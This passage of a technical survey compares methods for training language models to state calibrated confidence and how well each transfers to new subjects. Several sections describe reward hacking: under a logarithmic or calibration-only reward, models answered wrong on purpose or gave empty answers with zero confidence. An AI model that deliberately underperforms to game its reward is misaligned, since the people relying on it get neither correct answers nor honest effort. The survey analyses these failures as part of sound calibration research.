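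*ConfTuner* appears to contradict the claim that training fails across task families. HotpotQA asks for facts from Wikipedia and GSM8K for calculations, yet after training on HotpotQA, Llama's stated confidence ranked its GSM8K answers as well as it did after training on GSM8K itself. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by only about one point. The evidence for transfer in the opposite direction is mixed. Training on GSM8K roughly halved the ECE on HotpotQA and TriviaQA, but it did not improve the ranking on TriviaQA and made it slightly worse on HotpotQA.

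The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues also gave mixed results. After trivia training, GPT-4.1-mini lost accuracy on mathematics, which is the kind of harm *Confidence is Not Universal* describes, but its ECE and AUROC improved in the same test. Llama lost little accuracy. The harm can therefore occur but is not a general rule, at least in comparisons with an untrained model.

The conflict may largely disappear when the tasks are compared. The prompts in *ConfTuner* contained no source documents, and Steyvers and colleagues removed the passages that come with TriviaQA, so the models in both studies had to recall facts from memory and, for HotpotQA, combine them. The retrieval family in *Confidence is Not Universal* includes copying, and its uncertainty is about where the evidence is, which suggests that its tasks supply a text to search. If so, HotpotQA without its documents is closer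 to the reasoning family, and *ConfTuner* did not test transfer between the retrieval and reasoning families.

Work on research agents, which search for documents before answering, gives some independent support for splitting confidence in two. *DualStake* (2026) had Qwen2.5 7B state its confidence in its evidence and, separately, in its answer. Confidence in the evidence was more informative than confidence in the answer about whether the answer was right. Changing the model's internal activity at the end of the evidence confidence statement also affected the stated answer confidence much more than changing it at the end of the answer, even though the answer was closer to that statement of answer confidence in the text.

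Current commercial models also behave differently on reasoning and recall, even without such training. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after solving a problem. Both were worse calibrated on mathematics and logic than on trivia, where their confidence changed less after solving. On logic problems, Claude's ECE rose from 0.34 to 0.47 and its AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70 after it worked out an answer. Because the confidence signal can get worse during reasoning but stays fairly stable during recall, a single rule is unlikely to suit both.

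In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2026) trained models to base their confidence more closely on the answer they had given. They report strong generalisation to unseen settings with no loss of task performance. This suggests that some failures of transfer come from confidence that depends too much on the question.

HotpotQA would allow a direct test of the two-family claim, because its questions come with Wikipedia passages. One could train the same model on these questions with and without the passages, then test both versions on GSM8K. If only the version trained with passages transferred badly, the cause would be searching a text for evidence, since both versions would have trained on the same subject matter.

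## Reinforcement learning with a calibration reward, tested on new subjects

Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA with Wikipedia passages supplied. After training, its stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers to school mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.74, up from 0.52. By contrast, *Confidence is Not Universal* found that supervised confidence training on retrieval tasks did not carry over to reasoning. One obvious difference is that Damani and colleagues used reinforcement learning and rewarded the model for calibrated confidence as well as correct answers.

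### The reward

Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, writes an answer, writes an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

A right answer therefore earns $1 - (1-q)^2$ and a wrong one loses $q^2$. This reward uses one function of confidence for right answers and another for wrong ones. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) study rewards of this general form in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*.

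Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right and its second-best answer has a 30% chance:

| What the model writes | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer, 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| Best answer, 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| Best answer, 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| Second-best answer, 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| A deliberately wrong answer, 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

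Overstating and understating confidence both cost the model reward, and so does choosing the weaker answer.

The proof has two steps. The bonus for a right answer doesn't depend on $q$, so any proper scoring rule makes the true probability the best confidence to state. It remains to show that a more probable answer earns more when the model is honest. Let $\lambda$ be the bonus, and let $S(p,1)$ and $S(p,0)$ be the penalties for stating $p$ when the answer is right and when it is wrong. The average reward rises with $p$ as long as

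$$S(p,1) - S(p,0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for every } p.$$

For the Brier score, the left side is $1 - 2p$, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the logarithmic score, it is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no finite bonus is enough. With the logarithmic score and a bonus of 1, a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher expected reward than any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

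Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also answer "−1" with 0% confidence. With the logarithmic score, it soon answered "−1" almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration and no right answers. With the Brier score, it got 34% right and had an ECE of 0.02. The logarithmic version did not collapse on HotpotQA, however, so a reward can favour deliberate errors that the model never tries. Its accuracy there was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version, and both had an ECE of 0.21 on new datasets.

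### Training on HotpotQA

Damani and colleagues started their main experiment from the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, a model trained only to predict text. The training set had 20,000 HotpotQA questions with eight paragraphs each. They removed both relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third, so the model often had to answer with evidence missing.

The researchers compared RLCR with correctness-only reinforcement learning on the same questions. They also trained a second copy of Qwen2.5 7B to classify the correctness-only model's solutions as correct or incorrect. The new datasets were TriviaQA, SimpleQA (obscure facts), CommonsenseQA, GPQA (graduate-level science), GSM8K and MATH-500.

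| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | New: accuracy | New: ECE | New: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 54% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Correctness-only training made the model state nearly 100% confidence whatever the question. Its ECE still fell on HotpotQA because its accuracy rose by 23 points, but on the new datasets its accuracy hardly changed and its ECE rose. In other models, the ECE on new datasets rose little or not at all, staying at 0.48 for OLMo 2 7B and going from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3 8B. The way the researchers asked for confidence also contributed to the harm. The model was never asked for a confidence during correctness-only training,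 so they obtained one by adding a sentence to its finished reply. When they asked the Qwen2.5 model to analyse its uncertainty first, its ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.39.

RLCR lowered the ECE on new datasets for all three models, to 0.20 for OLMo and 0.17 for Qwen3. The averages for Qwen2.5 hide large differences between datasets:

| New dataset | RLCR accuracy | ECE, base | ECE, classifier | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, RLCR |
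|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12% | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPQA | 42% | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 45% | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K | 86% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

RLCR was best calibrated on TriviaQA, where its accuracy was almost the same as on HotpotQA, and worst on SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA, where its accuracy was lowest and highest. If it was overconfident throughout SimpleQA and underconfident throughout CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, although its accuracy differed by 79 points. A model that always stated 62%, RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA, would have had an average ECE of 0.24 on these six datasets. A model could therefore achieve most of the improvement from 0.40 to 0.21 without distinguishing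 between questions.

The AUROC of 0.68 is better evidence of transfer, since a constant confidence would score 0.50. RLCR's average Brier score was also better than the constant's, at 0.21 against 0.25. Damani and colleagues concede that calibration error on new domains is "often high in an absolute sense" and that the model may give high confidence to several contradictory answers. The confidences for different sampled answers to the same HotpotQA question added up to roughly 100%, as they should, but the totals were often higher on new datasets.

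### Training on mathematics

In a second experiment, the researchers trained on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They also tried a short supervised warm-up before the reinforcement learning. They had DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, write analyses of possible errors in 500 of the base model's solutions, then trained the base model to imitate these analyses, which contained no confidence numbers.

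| Method | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | New: accuracy | New: ECE | New: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.39 | 0.56 | 48% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Correctness only | 0.26 | 0.47 | 53% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 0.10 | 0.78 | 53% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| RLCR | 0.10 | 0.67 | 51% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Warm-up, then RLCR | 0.08 | 0.78 | 44% | 0.18 | 0.66 |

The five new datasets were HotpotQA and the four non-mathematical ones from the first experiment. Without the warm-up, RLCR beat the classifier on new datasets by 0.05 in AUROC and 0.08 in ECE, compared with 0.10 and 0.03 after HotpotQA training. Another version of the classifier, trained on the Brier score, had an ECE of 0.27 and an AUROC of 0.57.

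The warm-up gave the best calibration but lowered accuracy on new subjects by seven points. When the researchers read the model's replies, they found that it often worked out the correct answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the space for the final answer. They had first suspected that it had forgotten earlier knowledge. Adding a line to the prompt that told the model not to do this on non-mathematical questions raised accuracy to 50%. The ECE then rose to 0.21 and the AUROC fell to 0.62, so some of the apparent gain in ranking may have come from errors that were easy to recognise.

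Damani and colleagues offer three guesses about why RLCR transferred better than the classifier. Writing about uncertainty may help the model reflect on it. The model's accuracy keeps changing during training, so its confidence has to keep adapting, which may make the skill more robust. Finally, the same model solves the problem and judges the solution, so its judgement can draw on the information it used to solve the problem.

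They did not test these guesses separately, but one experiment bears on the first. When they told the HotpotQA-trained model to skip the written analysis, its ECE on new datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26, compared with 0.46 for the correctness-only model. So the analysis helps, but most of the improvement over correctness-only training remains without it.

### Rewarding only the confidence

A model can exploit a reward for calibration alone in the same way as the logarithmic score in the toy task. When Damani and colleagues applied such a reward to whole replies, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) avoids this by fixing the answer first. The model then states a confidence from 0 to 10, and only that number affects the reward. The model can't increase its reward by answering badly,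 so a logarithmic score is safe. The researchers clip the score near 0 and 10 because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

The study trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA and tested it on CommonsenseQA and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The strongest trained method it compared against was a probe that reads the model's internal activity.

| Test | ECE: untrained | ECE: probe | ECE: reinforcement | AUROC: untrained | AUROC: probe | AUROC: reinforcement |
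|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| MedQA | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The trained model ranked its answers better than the untrained one on both new datasets, but much worse than it did on trivia. On CommonsenseQA the ECE hardly changed, although the miscalibration reversed direction. The untrained model was evidently overconfident. The trained model got 72% right, and with that ECE it could have been overconfident at every level only if its average confidence exceeded 100%. If it was underconfident at every level, its average stated confidence was about 42%. CommonsenseQA also has a new format, multiple choice instead of free answers, and the researchers did not test the effects of format and subject separately.

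Bani-Harouni and colleagues also took a model trained on single-answer questions and tested it on QAMPARI, where each question has several answers. Its ECE was 0.18 and its AUROC 0.66, compared with 0.53 and 0.60 for the untrained model. A model trained on QAMPARI itself did better, with an ECE of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.73.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to estimate, before it starts reasoning, how likely it is to solve a problem and, afterwards, how likely its solution is to be right. The model samples several solutions to each problem. The reward uses squared error to compare the first estimate with the share of those solutions that are right, and the second with whether the one solution that estimate follows is right. The model also earns a reward for right answers.

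The researchers trained a 7B and a 30B model on mathematics problems selected by Damani and colleagues and reran RLCR under the same conditions. The scores below use the confidence stated after reasoning:

| Model | Test | CALIBER accuracy | ECE: correctness only | ECE: RLCR | ECE: CALIBER | AUROC: RLCR | AUROC: CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | GPQA | 38% | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
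| | TriviaQA | 63% | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| | SimpleQA | 5% | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 30B | GPQA | 58% | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| | TriviaQA | 57% | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| | SimpleQA | 5% | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

CALIBER had a lower ECE than RLCR in all six tests, though its ranking was clearly better in only two. The 30B model's GPQA result is notable because its accuracy there was 24 points lower than on the mathematics test, so its average confidence must have fallen too.

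SimpleQA is the extreme case, because the models answered only 5% of its questions correctly, compared with about 80% of the mathematics problems. If CALIBER was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 35% at 7B and 45% at 30B. That is far below its confidence in mathematics, but the drop should have been about twice as large to match the drop in accuracy. Always stating 0% would have given an ECE of 0.05.

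To test whether the targets matter, Finlay and colleagues swapped them, training the confidence before reasoning on the single outcome and the confidence after reasoning on the shared success rate. At 7B, this made almost no difference to the ECE in mathematics (0.02 against 0.03). On the new datasets, the swapped version had a higher ECE in all six comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.23, while the AUROC rose in some and fell in others. The choice of target therefore mainly affected the level of confidence.

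One explanation is that a success rate shared by every solution to a problem teaches the model to judge the problem, using cues that may change with the subject. The evidence is cleaner at 7B than at 30B. CALIBER's first stage, which trains only the first confidence, lasted 400 steps at 7B and 100 at 30B. The swapped version's first stage apparently lasted 400 steps at both sizes, so the training schedule may account for some of the 30B difference.

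The second confidence changed only modestly in response to the solution. On the new datasets, the 7B model raised its confidence by an average of 5 points after right answers and lowered it by 4 after wrong ones.

### Written numbers and a direct readout

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that having a model write its confidence as a number is itself a limitation. The written number is one random draw from those the model might have written, and trained models still tend to use only a few values. The paper's method, CREDO, adds two special tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. At the end of a reply, a program calculates confidence by dividing the probability of the high-confidence token by the combined probability of both. This value changes smoothly with the model's weights, so training can fit it to outcomes by ordinary regression while reinforcement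 learning improves the answers.

The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on either mathematics or code and tested it on both, averaging over three runs. To measure how much writing a single number worsens RLCR's score, they also scored it using a weighted average of all the digits it might have written.

| Method | Code → mathematics: ECE | Code → mathematics: AUROC | Mathematics → code: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
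| Correctness only | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| RLCR, written number | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| RLCR, average over digits | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| CREDO | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

Averaging over the digits slightly improved RLCR's ranking and left its ECE unchanged, so random variation in the written number explains little of CREDO's advantage. The direct readout was also not enough by itself. In a single run tested on mathematics, the same two-token readout had an ECE of 0.09 when the researchers trained it by regression and 0.26 when they trained it only through the reward. Regression on written digits was about as poorly calibrated as the reward-only version, with an ECE of 0.25.

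On the mathematics tests, training on code gave almost as low an ECE as training on mathematics (0.12 against 0.10 for CREDO, 0.17 against 0.16 for RLCR). On the code tests, training on mathematics gave a much higher ECE than training on code (0.14 against 0.06 for CREDO, 0.23 against 0.08 for RLCR). The accuracy shifts fit this pattern, as the mathematics-trained models got 68% to 75% right in mathematics but only 50% in code, while the code-trained models were only about four points less accurate in mathematics than in code.

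### Whether reinforcement learning itself improves transfer

RLCR beat a classifier on new subjects, and Rewarding Doubt beat a probe. These results do not show that a calibration reward transfers better than supervised training on the same model, data and labels, because the methods also differed in other ways. The probe left the model unchanged, while the reinforcement learning updated it through adapters. Kapoor and colleagues found that adapters greatly improved transfer between formats even with supervised training.

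Another experiment by Damani and colleagues provides the closest match. They started from the correctness-only model and rewarded only its analysis and confidence, not its solutions. On the new datasets, this model had an ECE of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.57. The supervised classifier, which judged the solutions of the same correctness-only model, had 0.24 and 0.58. Reinforcement learning thus showed no advantage once the model had already learned to answer, even though the model wrote an analysis and judged its own solutions. The benefit of RLCR may come from learning to answer and to state confidence at the same time, which is the second of the researchers' guesses. They also suggest that a correctness-only model may be a poor starting point because its replies have become less varied.

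*ConfTuner* used supervised training on HotpotQA without passages and obtained similar transfer. Its version of Qwen2.5 7B averaged an ECE of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.68 on four new datasets, compared with 0.21 and 0.68 for RLCR on six. The comparison is rough because the test sets overlap only partly. But *ConfTuner* needed about 2,000 graded answers, while RLCR sampled 32 replies to each of 20,000 questions, or 640,000 in all.

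The source of the training answers may matter more than the choice between a reward and a supervised loss. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics with separate rewards for answers and confidence. When they trained calibration on answers not sampled from the current model, ECE on mathematics rose from 0.13 to 0.22 and accuracy fell from 61% to 56%.

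The supervised comparisons also vary widely in strength. A small classifier that Ma and colleagues trained on token-level statistics reached an AUROC of only 0.58 on mathematics. Fan and colleagues attached a supervised output to a correctness-only version of the same model and reached 0.90, compared with 0.84 for RLCR in the same experiment. They tested that output only on the domain it was trained on, so its AUROC on new subjects is unknown.

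## Harder problems: whether confidence falls when accuracy falls

Most of the tests on new subjects also changed the difficulty, so they can't show how confidence responds to difficulty alone. One recent test of released models, used as their developers supplied them, varies the difficulty while keeping the task the same.

### Released models on questions of known difficulty

Michael and colleagues built the test, LifeEval, from US life tables. The model reads a person's sex and an age the person has reached, then predicts the age at death. It also states how likely the prediction is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the true age at death. The life tables give the actual probability for any prediction. A narrower margin makes the question harder without changing anything else.

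The researchers tested 11 models. With a 20-year margin, the models' average stated confidence was 80.5%, and their actual probability of being right was 92.0%. With a one-year margin, confidence was 34.2% and the probability of being right was 9.6%. Confidence therefore fell by 46 percentage points, while the probability of being right fell by 82.

Models differ widely, which these averages don't show. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the odds of a correct answer and 1 means that confidence doesn't change. Five reasoning models averaged 0.17, and six chat models averaged 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

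The reasoning models may have benefited from memorising the life tables. An automated judge found strong signs of memorisation in over 70% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only one of the 751 replies from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which still scored 0.18.

LifeEval also makes the difficulty obvious, since the margin is part of the question. When models had to judge the difficulty themselves, the confidence of some followed their accuracy much less closely. GPT-4o averaged 86% confidence on a set of law-school logic puzzles and got 36% right, but averaged 79% confidence on a set of English comprehension questions and got 93% right. Both Llama 3.1 models in the study were also more confident on the puzzles than on the English questions.

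*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared high-school, college and expert questions in three sciences. In physics, GPT-4o's accuracy was 72%, 67% and 43% at the three levels, and its ECE was 0.21, 0.25 and 0.43. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 93%, 92% and 87%.

The researchers then had models read ten questions and estimate how many they could answer, without answering any. This halved GPT-4o's ECE on expert physics to 0.21 and made its confidence follow accuracy more closely. For Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, it mostly lowered confidence at every level. Claude's ECE on high-school biology, where it got about 90% right, rose from 0.02 to 0.11.

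*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on a graduate economics exam and also had them rate each task's difficulty without solving it. The models could pick out the very hardest tasks, but for the rest, their ratings barely tracked their own success.

A model that judges difficulty poorly can still judge its own attempts. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) held difficulty constant across nine benchmarks and four models, and stated confidence separated right from wrong attempts with an average AUROC of 0.74. This fits the Bayes account, in which a shift in accuracy can miscalibrate the probabilities without changing how they rank the attempts.

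### Why a calibration reward may not be enough

A calibration reward penalises overconfidence directly, but when a model trained with one meets harder problems, its confidence can still fall much less than its accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on about 37,000 mathematics questions with RLCR, which rewards right answers and subtracts a Brier penalty. The trained model got 90.8% right on MATH-500 and 51.8% on the harder MinervaMath, a drop of 39 percentage points. Its average confidence dropped by only 9.7 points, from about 84% to 75%.

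Their explanation starts with the models' behavior before training, when Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B all stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies. Their stated confidence clustered at high values even when they were wrong. Reinforcement learning scores only what the model writes, so a model that almost never writes "30%" gets almost no feedback showing that 30% would have scored higher.

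The argument can be made exact:

1. The model chooses among a fixed set of confidence values $c_1, \dots, c_K$ and writes $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$.
2. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected calibration reward for writing $c_i$ is $u_i = -p(1-p) - (c_i-p)^2$.
3. The model's average reward is $J = \sum_j \pi_j u_j$. Each $\pi_i$ depends on a raw score $\eta_i$, and training changes that score in proportion to

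$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

4. The rewards $u_i$ differ from each other by at most 1. The change for a value that the model writes 1% of the time therefore can't exceed 0.01, however good that value would be.

If the model writes a single value with probability $1-\varepsilon$, the changes to all the scores add up to at most $2\varepsilon$ in absolute size.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model chooses between writing 90% and 30%. The expected rewards are −0.57 and −0.21, so 30% is much better. But the push towards it depends on how often the model already writes it:

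| Chance of writing 30% | Average reward | Push towards 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.390 | 0.090 |
| 10% | −0.534 | 0.032 |
| 1% | −0.566 | 0.004 |

The push is about 25 times weaker in the last row than in the first. Wang and colleagues sampled eight replies per question during training. If each reply has a 1% chance of containing the better number, there is a 92% probability that none of the eight does.

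The bound limits only how fast the model learns. Training still moves its confidence towards 30%, and enough training could in principle get it there. The derivation also treats each situation separately, whereas a real network uses the same weights for all questions, so what it learns on one can change its confidence on another. The stronger evidence comes from training runs with RLCR and two other calibration rewards, in which ECE fell from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The models had lowered their average confidence without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

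Finlay and colleagues had a similar problem with CALIBER. When they trained everything together from the start, the confidence stated before reasoning collapsed to a few values and never recovered. Their algorithm compares replies to the same problem, and this confidence has the same target in all of them, so when the stated numbers barely differ, the rewards barely differ either. CALIBER's first stage therefore trains that confidence alone.

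One of their comparison methods, a simplified version of an earlier method called CoCA, asks for confidence only before reasoning. They trained a 30B model with it on mathematics and got an ECE of 0.023 there, almost as good as CALIBER's. The last column below shows the average confidence implied by these scores if the model was slightly underconfident in mathematics and overconfident elsewhere:

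| Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82.8% | 0.023 | 0.51 | 80.5% |
| TriviaQA | 62.1% | 0.183 | 0.50 | 80.4% |
| GPQA | 61.4% | 0.190 | 0.57 | 80.4% |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.756 | 0.49 | 80.5% |

The model had evidently learned to state about 80% whatever the question. On mathematics this looked like excellent calibration.

Another possible remedy is to change the reward. Tan and colleagues designed some rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence and others that do the reverse, and found that the trained models' confidence tended to be lower or higher, as intended. Lowering confidence overall should improve calibration on harder questions and worsen it on easier ones, since it doesn't teach the model to tell them apart.

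Tan and colleagues also found that a badly designed reward can lead models to give deliberately wrong answers to some questions in practical datasets. Deliberate errors increase the reward mainly on hard questions, so low confidence on those questions is a good sign only if the model is still trying to solve them.

### A supervised stage before reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues' remedy is CalibSFT, a stage of supervised training that teaches the model to use the whole range of confidences before reinforcement learning begins. They sampled 50 replies to each training question and replaced the confidence in each reply with the average of two numbers: the share of the 50 replies that were right, and a score of 1 if that reply was right or 0 if it was wrong.

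For a question that the model solves 20% of the time, a right reply gets a label of 60% and a wrong one gets 10%. The average label is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%, which matches the model's accuracy on the question, and right replies still get higher labels than wrong ones.

About 61% of these labels were exactly 0 or 1, because the model either always or never solved many of the questions. So the researchers selected the same number of replies for each label value, 34,900 in all. The model learned to state its confidence from all of these replies, but learned reasoning and answers only from the correct ones.

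They then ran five kinds of reinforcement learning, each with and without CalibSFT. The five were RLCR, ReDoubt (the method from *Rewarding Doubt*), the full version of CoCA, C3RL, and DCPO (Ma and colleagues' method). The table shows averages over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight general ones, most of which test factual knowledge. Arrows show the change when CalibSFT is run first.

| Method | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | General: ECE | General: AUROC |
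|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Correctness only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.824 → 0.863 | 0.312 → 0.182 | 0.694 → 0.713 |
| ReDoubt | 0.169 → 0.143 | 0.811 → 0.870 | 0.240 → 0.189 | 0.699 → 0.739 |
| CoCA | 0.200 → 0.185 | 0.807 → 0.856 | 0.241 → 0.189 | 0.668 → 0.712 |
| DCPO | 0.122 → 0.104 | 0.782 → 0.851 | 0.324 → 0.173 | 0.681 → 0.728 |
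| C3RL | 0.281 → 0.144 | 0.684 → 0.797 | 0.480 → 0.174 | 0.622 → 0.630 |

All five methods improved on every measure, and average accuracy rose by a little over one point. With Gemma 4 E2B in place of Qwen, CalibSFT cut RLCR's average ECE on six benchmarks from 0.234 to 0.125.

Stating the same confidence for every answer gives a baseline for the ECEs on the general benchmarks. The RLCR model got 71% right on held-out questions from its training collection, and always stating 71% would have given an ECE of 0.30 on the general benchmarks. RLCR without CalibSFT did no better than that. With CalibSFT, the ECE was 0.18, far below the 0.29 from always stating that model's own held-out accuracy. But always stating 50% would also have given 0.18, and CalibSFT's evenly spread labels average about 50%. The lower ECE could therefore come largely from the model starting RLCR with lower confidence.

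Other results show that confidence did begin to follow difficulty. After CalibSFT and RLCR, the model's ECE was 0.039 on MATH-500 and 0.120 on MinervaMath. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was at least 86% on MATH-500 and at most 64% on MinervaMath. The drop was therefore at least 22 points, compared with 10 points without CalibSFT. CalibSFT didn't only lower confidence, since confidence rose on MATH-500, where the model trained with RLCR alone was underconfident.

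Across benchmarks, the correlation between RLCR's average confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.96 in mathematics and from 0.51 to 0.73 on the general benchmarks. It also rose for the other four methods. But each correlation is based on only eight benchmarks, and it shows whether confidence tends to fall with accuracy, not by how much. If confidence dropped only one point for every ten-point drop in accuracy, the correlation could still be 1.

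Much of the overconfidence remained on the general benchmarks. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, the model trained with RLCR alone had an average stated confidence of about 76% but answered only 23% of the questions correctly. Adding CalibSFT lowered the average confidence to at most 55%, but accuracy was 24%.

#### CalibSFT without reinforcement learning

On the general benchmarks, CalibSFT alone improved calibration but worsened discrimination, lowering the ECE from 0.469 to 0.255 and the AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. On the easy school mathematics of GSM8K, the ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.306. The model got 95% of those questions right, so its average confidence was about 64% if it was underconfident throughout. The training made the model's confidence better at ranking its mathematics answers, but on other tasks it mainly made the model less confident.

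The picture is different on AIME 2026, a demanding American mathematics competition:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43% | 0.481 | 0.76 |
| CalibSFT only | 40% | 0.085 | 0.87 |
| RLCR | 48% | 0.232 | 0.94 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 53% | 0.120 | 0.92 |

CalibSFT alone was the best calibrated, perhaps partly because accuracy here was close to the average of its labels. Adding it before RLCR halved the ECE but slightly worsened the ranking. The ECE fell at every limit on reply length that the researchers tried, for example from 0.227 to 0.110 at 10,000 tokens. DCPO was an exception, because CalibSFT raised its ECE from 0.104 to 0.145 on AIME 2026 and also raised it on the 2024 and 2025 competitions.

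#### Formats and the role of variety

Wang and colleagues repeated the RLCR experiment with four ways of stating confidence. These are the results on the general benchmarks:

| Format | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| "Low", "medium" or "high" | 0.241 → 0.203 | 0.642 → 0.677 |
| 0 to 9 | 0.263 → 0.167 | 0.670 → 0.694 |
| Probability in steps of 0.05 | 0.328 → 0.193 | 0.687 → 0.712 |
| Probability in steps of 0.01 | 0.328 → 0.182 | 0.687 → 0.713 |

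The starting ECE of 0.328 differs slightly from the 0.312 in the main comparison. CalibSFT helped in every format, but each model was trained and tested in the same format, so this does not show transfer between formats. The confidence words are at a disadvantage on easy questions because "high" counts as only 75%, so a model that is right 95% of the time and always answers "high" has an ECE of 0.20.

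The researchers attribute the improvement to the wider range of confidences. The three most common values made up 66% of replies on the general benchmarks after RLCR alone, compared with 10% after CalibSFT and RLCR. But CalibSFT also gave the model better labels, and the experiments don't fully separate the two effects. A version without the balanced selection used far fewer values, yet directly after supervised training it had a similar ECE in mathematics (0.164 against 0.142) and a slightly better AUROC (0.817 against 0.799). Wang and colleagues did not report results for that version after reinforcement learning, which would be the decisive comparison. They also always followed CalibSFT with a calibration reward, so it is unknown whether the wide range would persist under correctness-only training.

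The gains matter if a system answers only when it is confident enough. Wang and colleagues looked for confidence thresholds that would keep errors among the answered questions below 20%, with a statistical guarantee. On the general benchmarks, the five methods could answer 17% to 23% of questions under this rule with CalibSFT, and none without it. A model that ranked its answers perfectly could have answered about 55%.

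### From easier to harder questions of the same kind

MinervaMath was harder than most of Wang and colleagues' training questions, but the general benchmarks also differed in subject. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to changing only the difficulty in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They trained Qwen3 14B on TriviaQA and tested it on three other sets of short factual questions, all harder for the model.

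Before training, the model's confidence fell much less than its accuracy. The implied confidences below assume that it was overconfident throughout:

| Test | Accuracy | ECE, stated | Implied confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 91% | 0.015 |
| NQ-Open | 44% | 0.436 | 88% | 0.078 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 80% | 0.014 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 73% | 0.075 |

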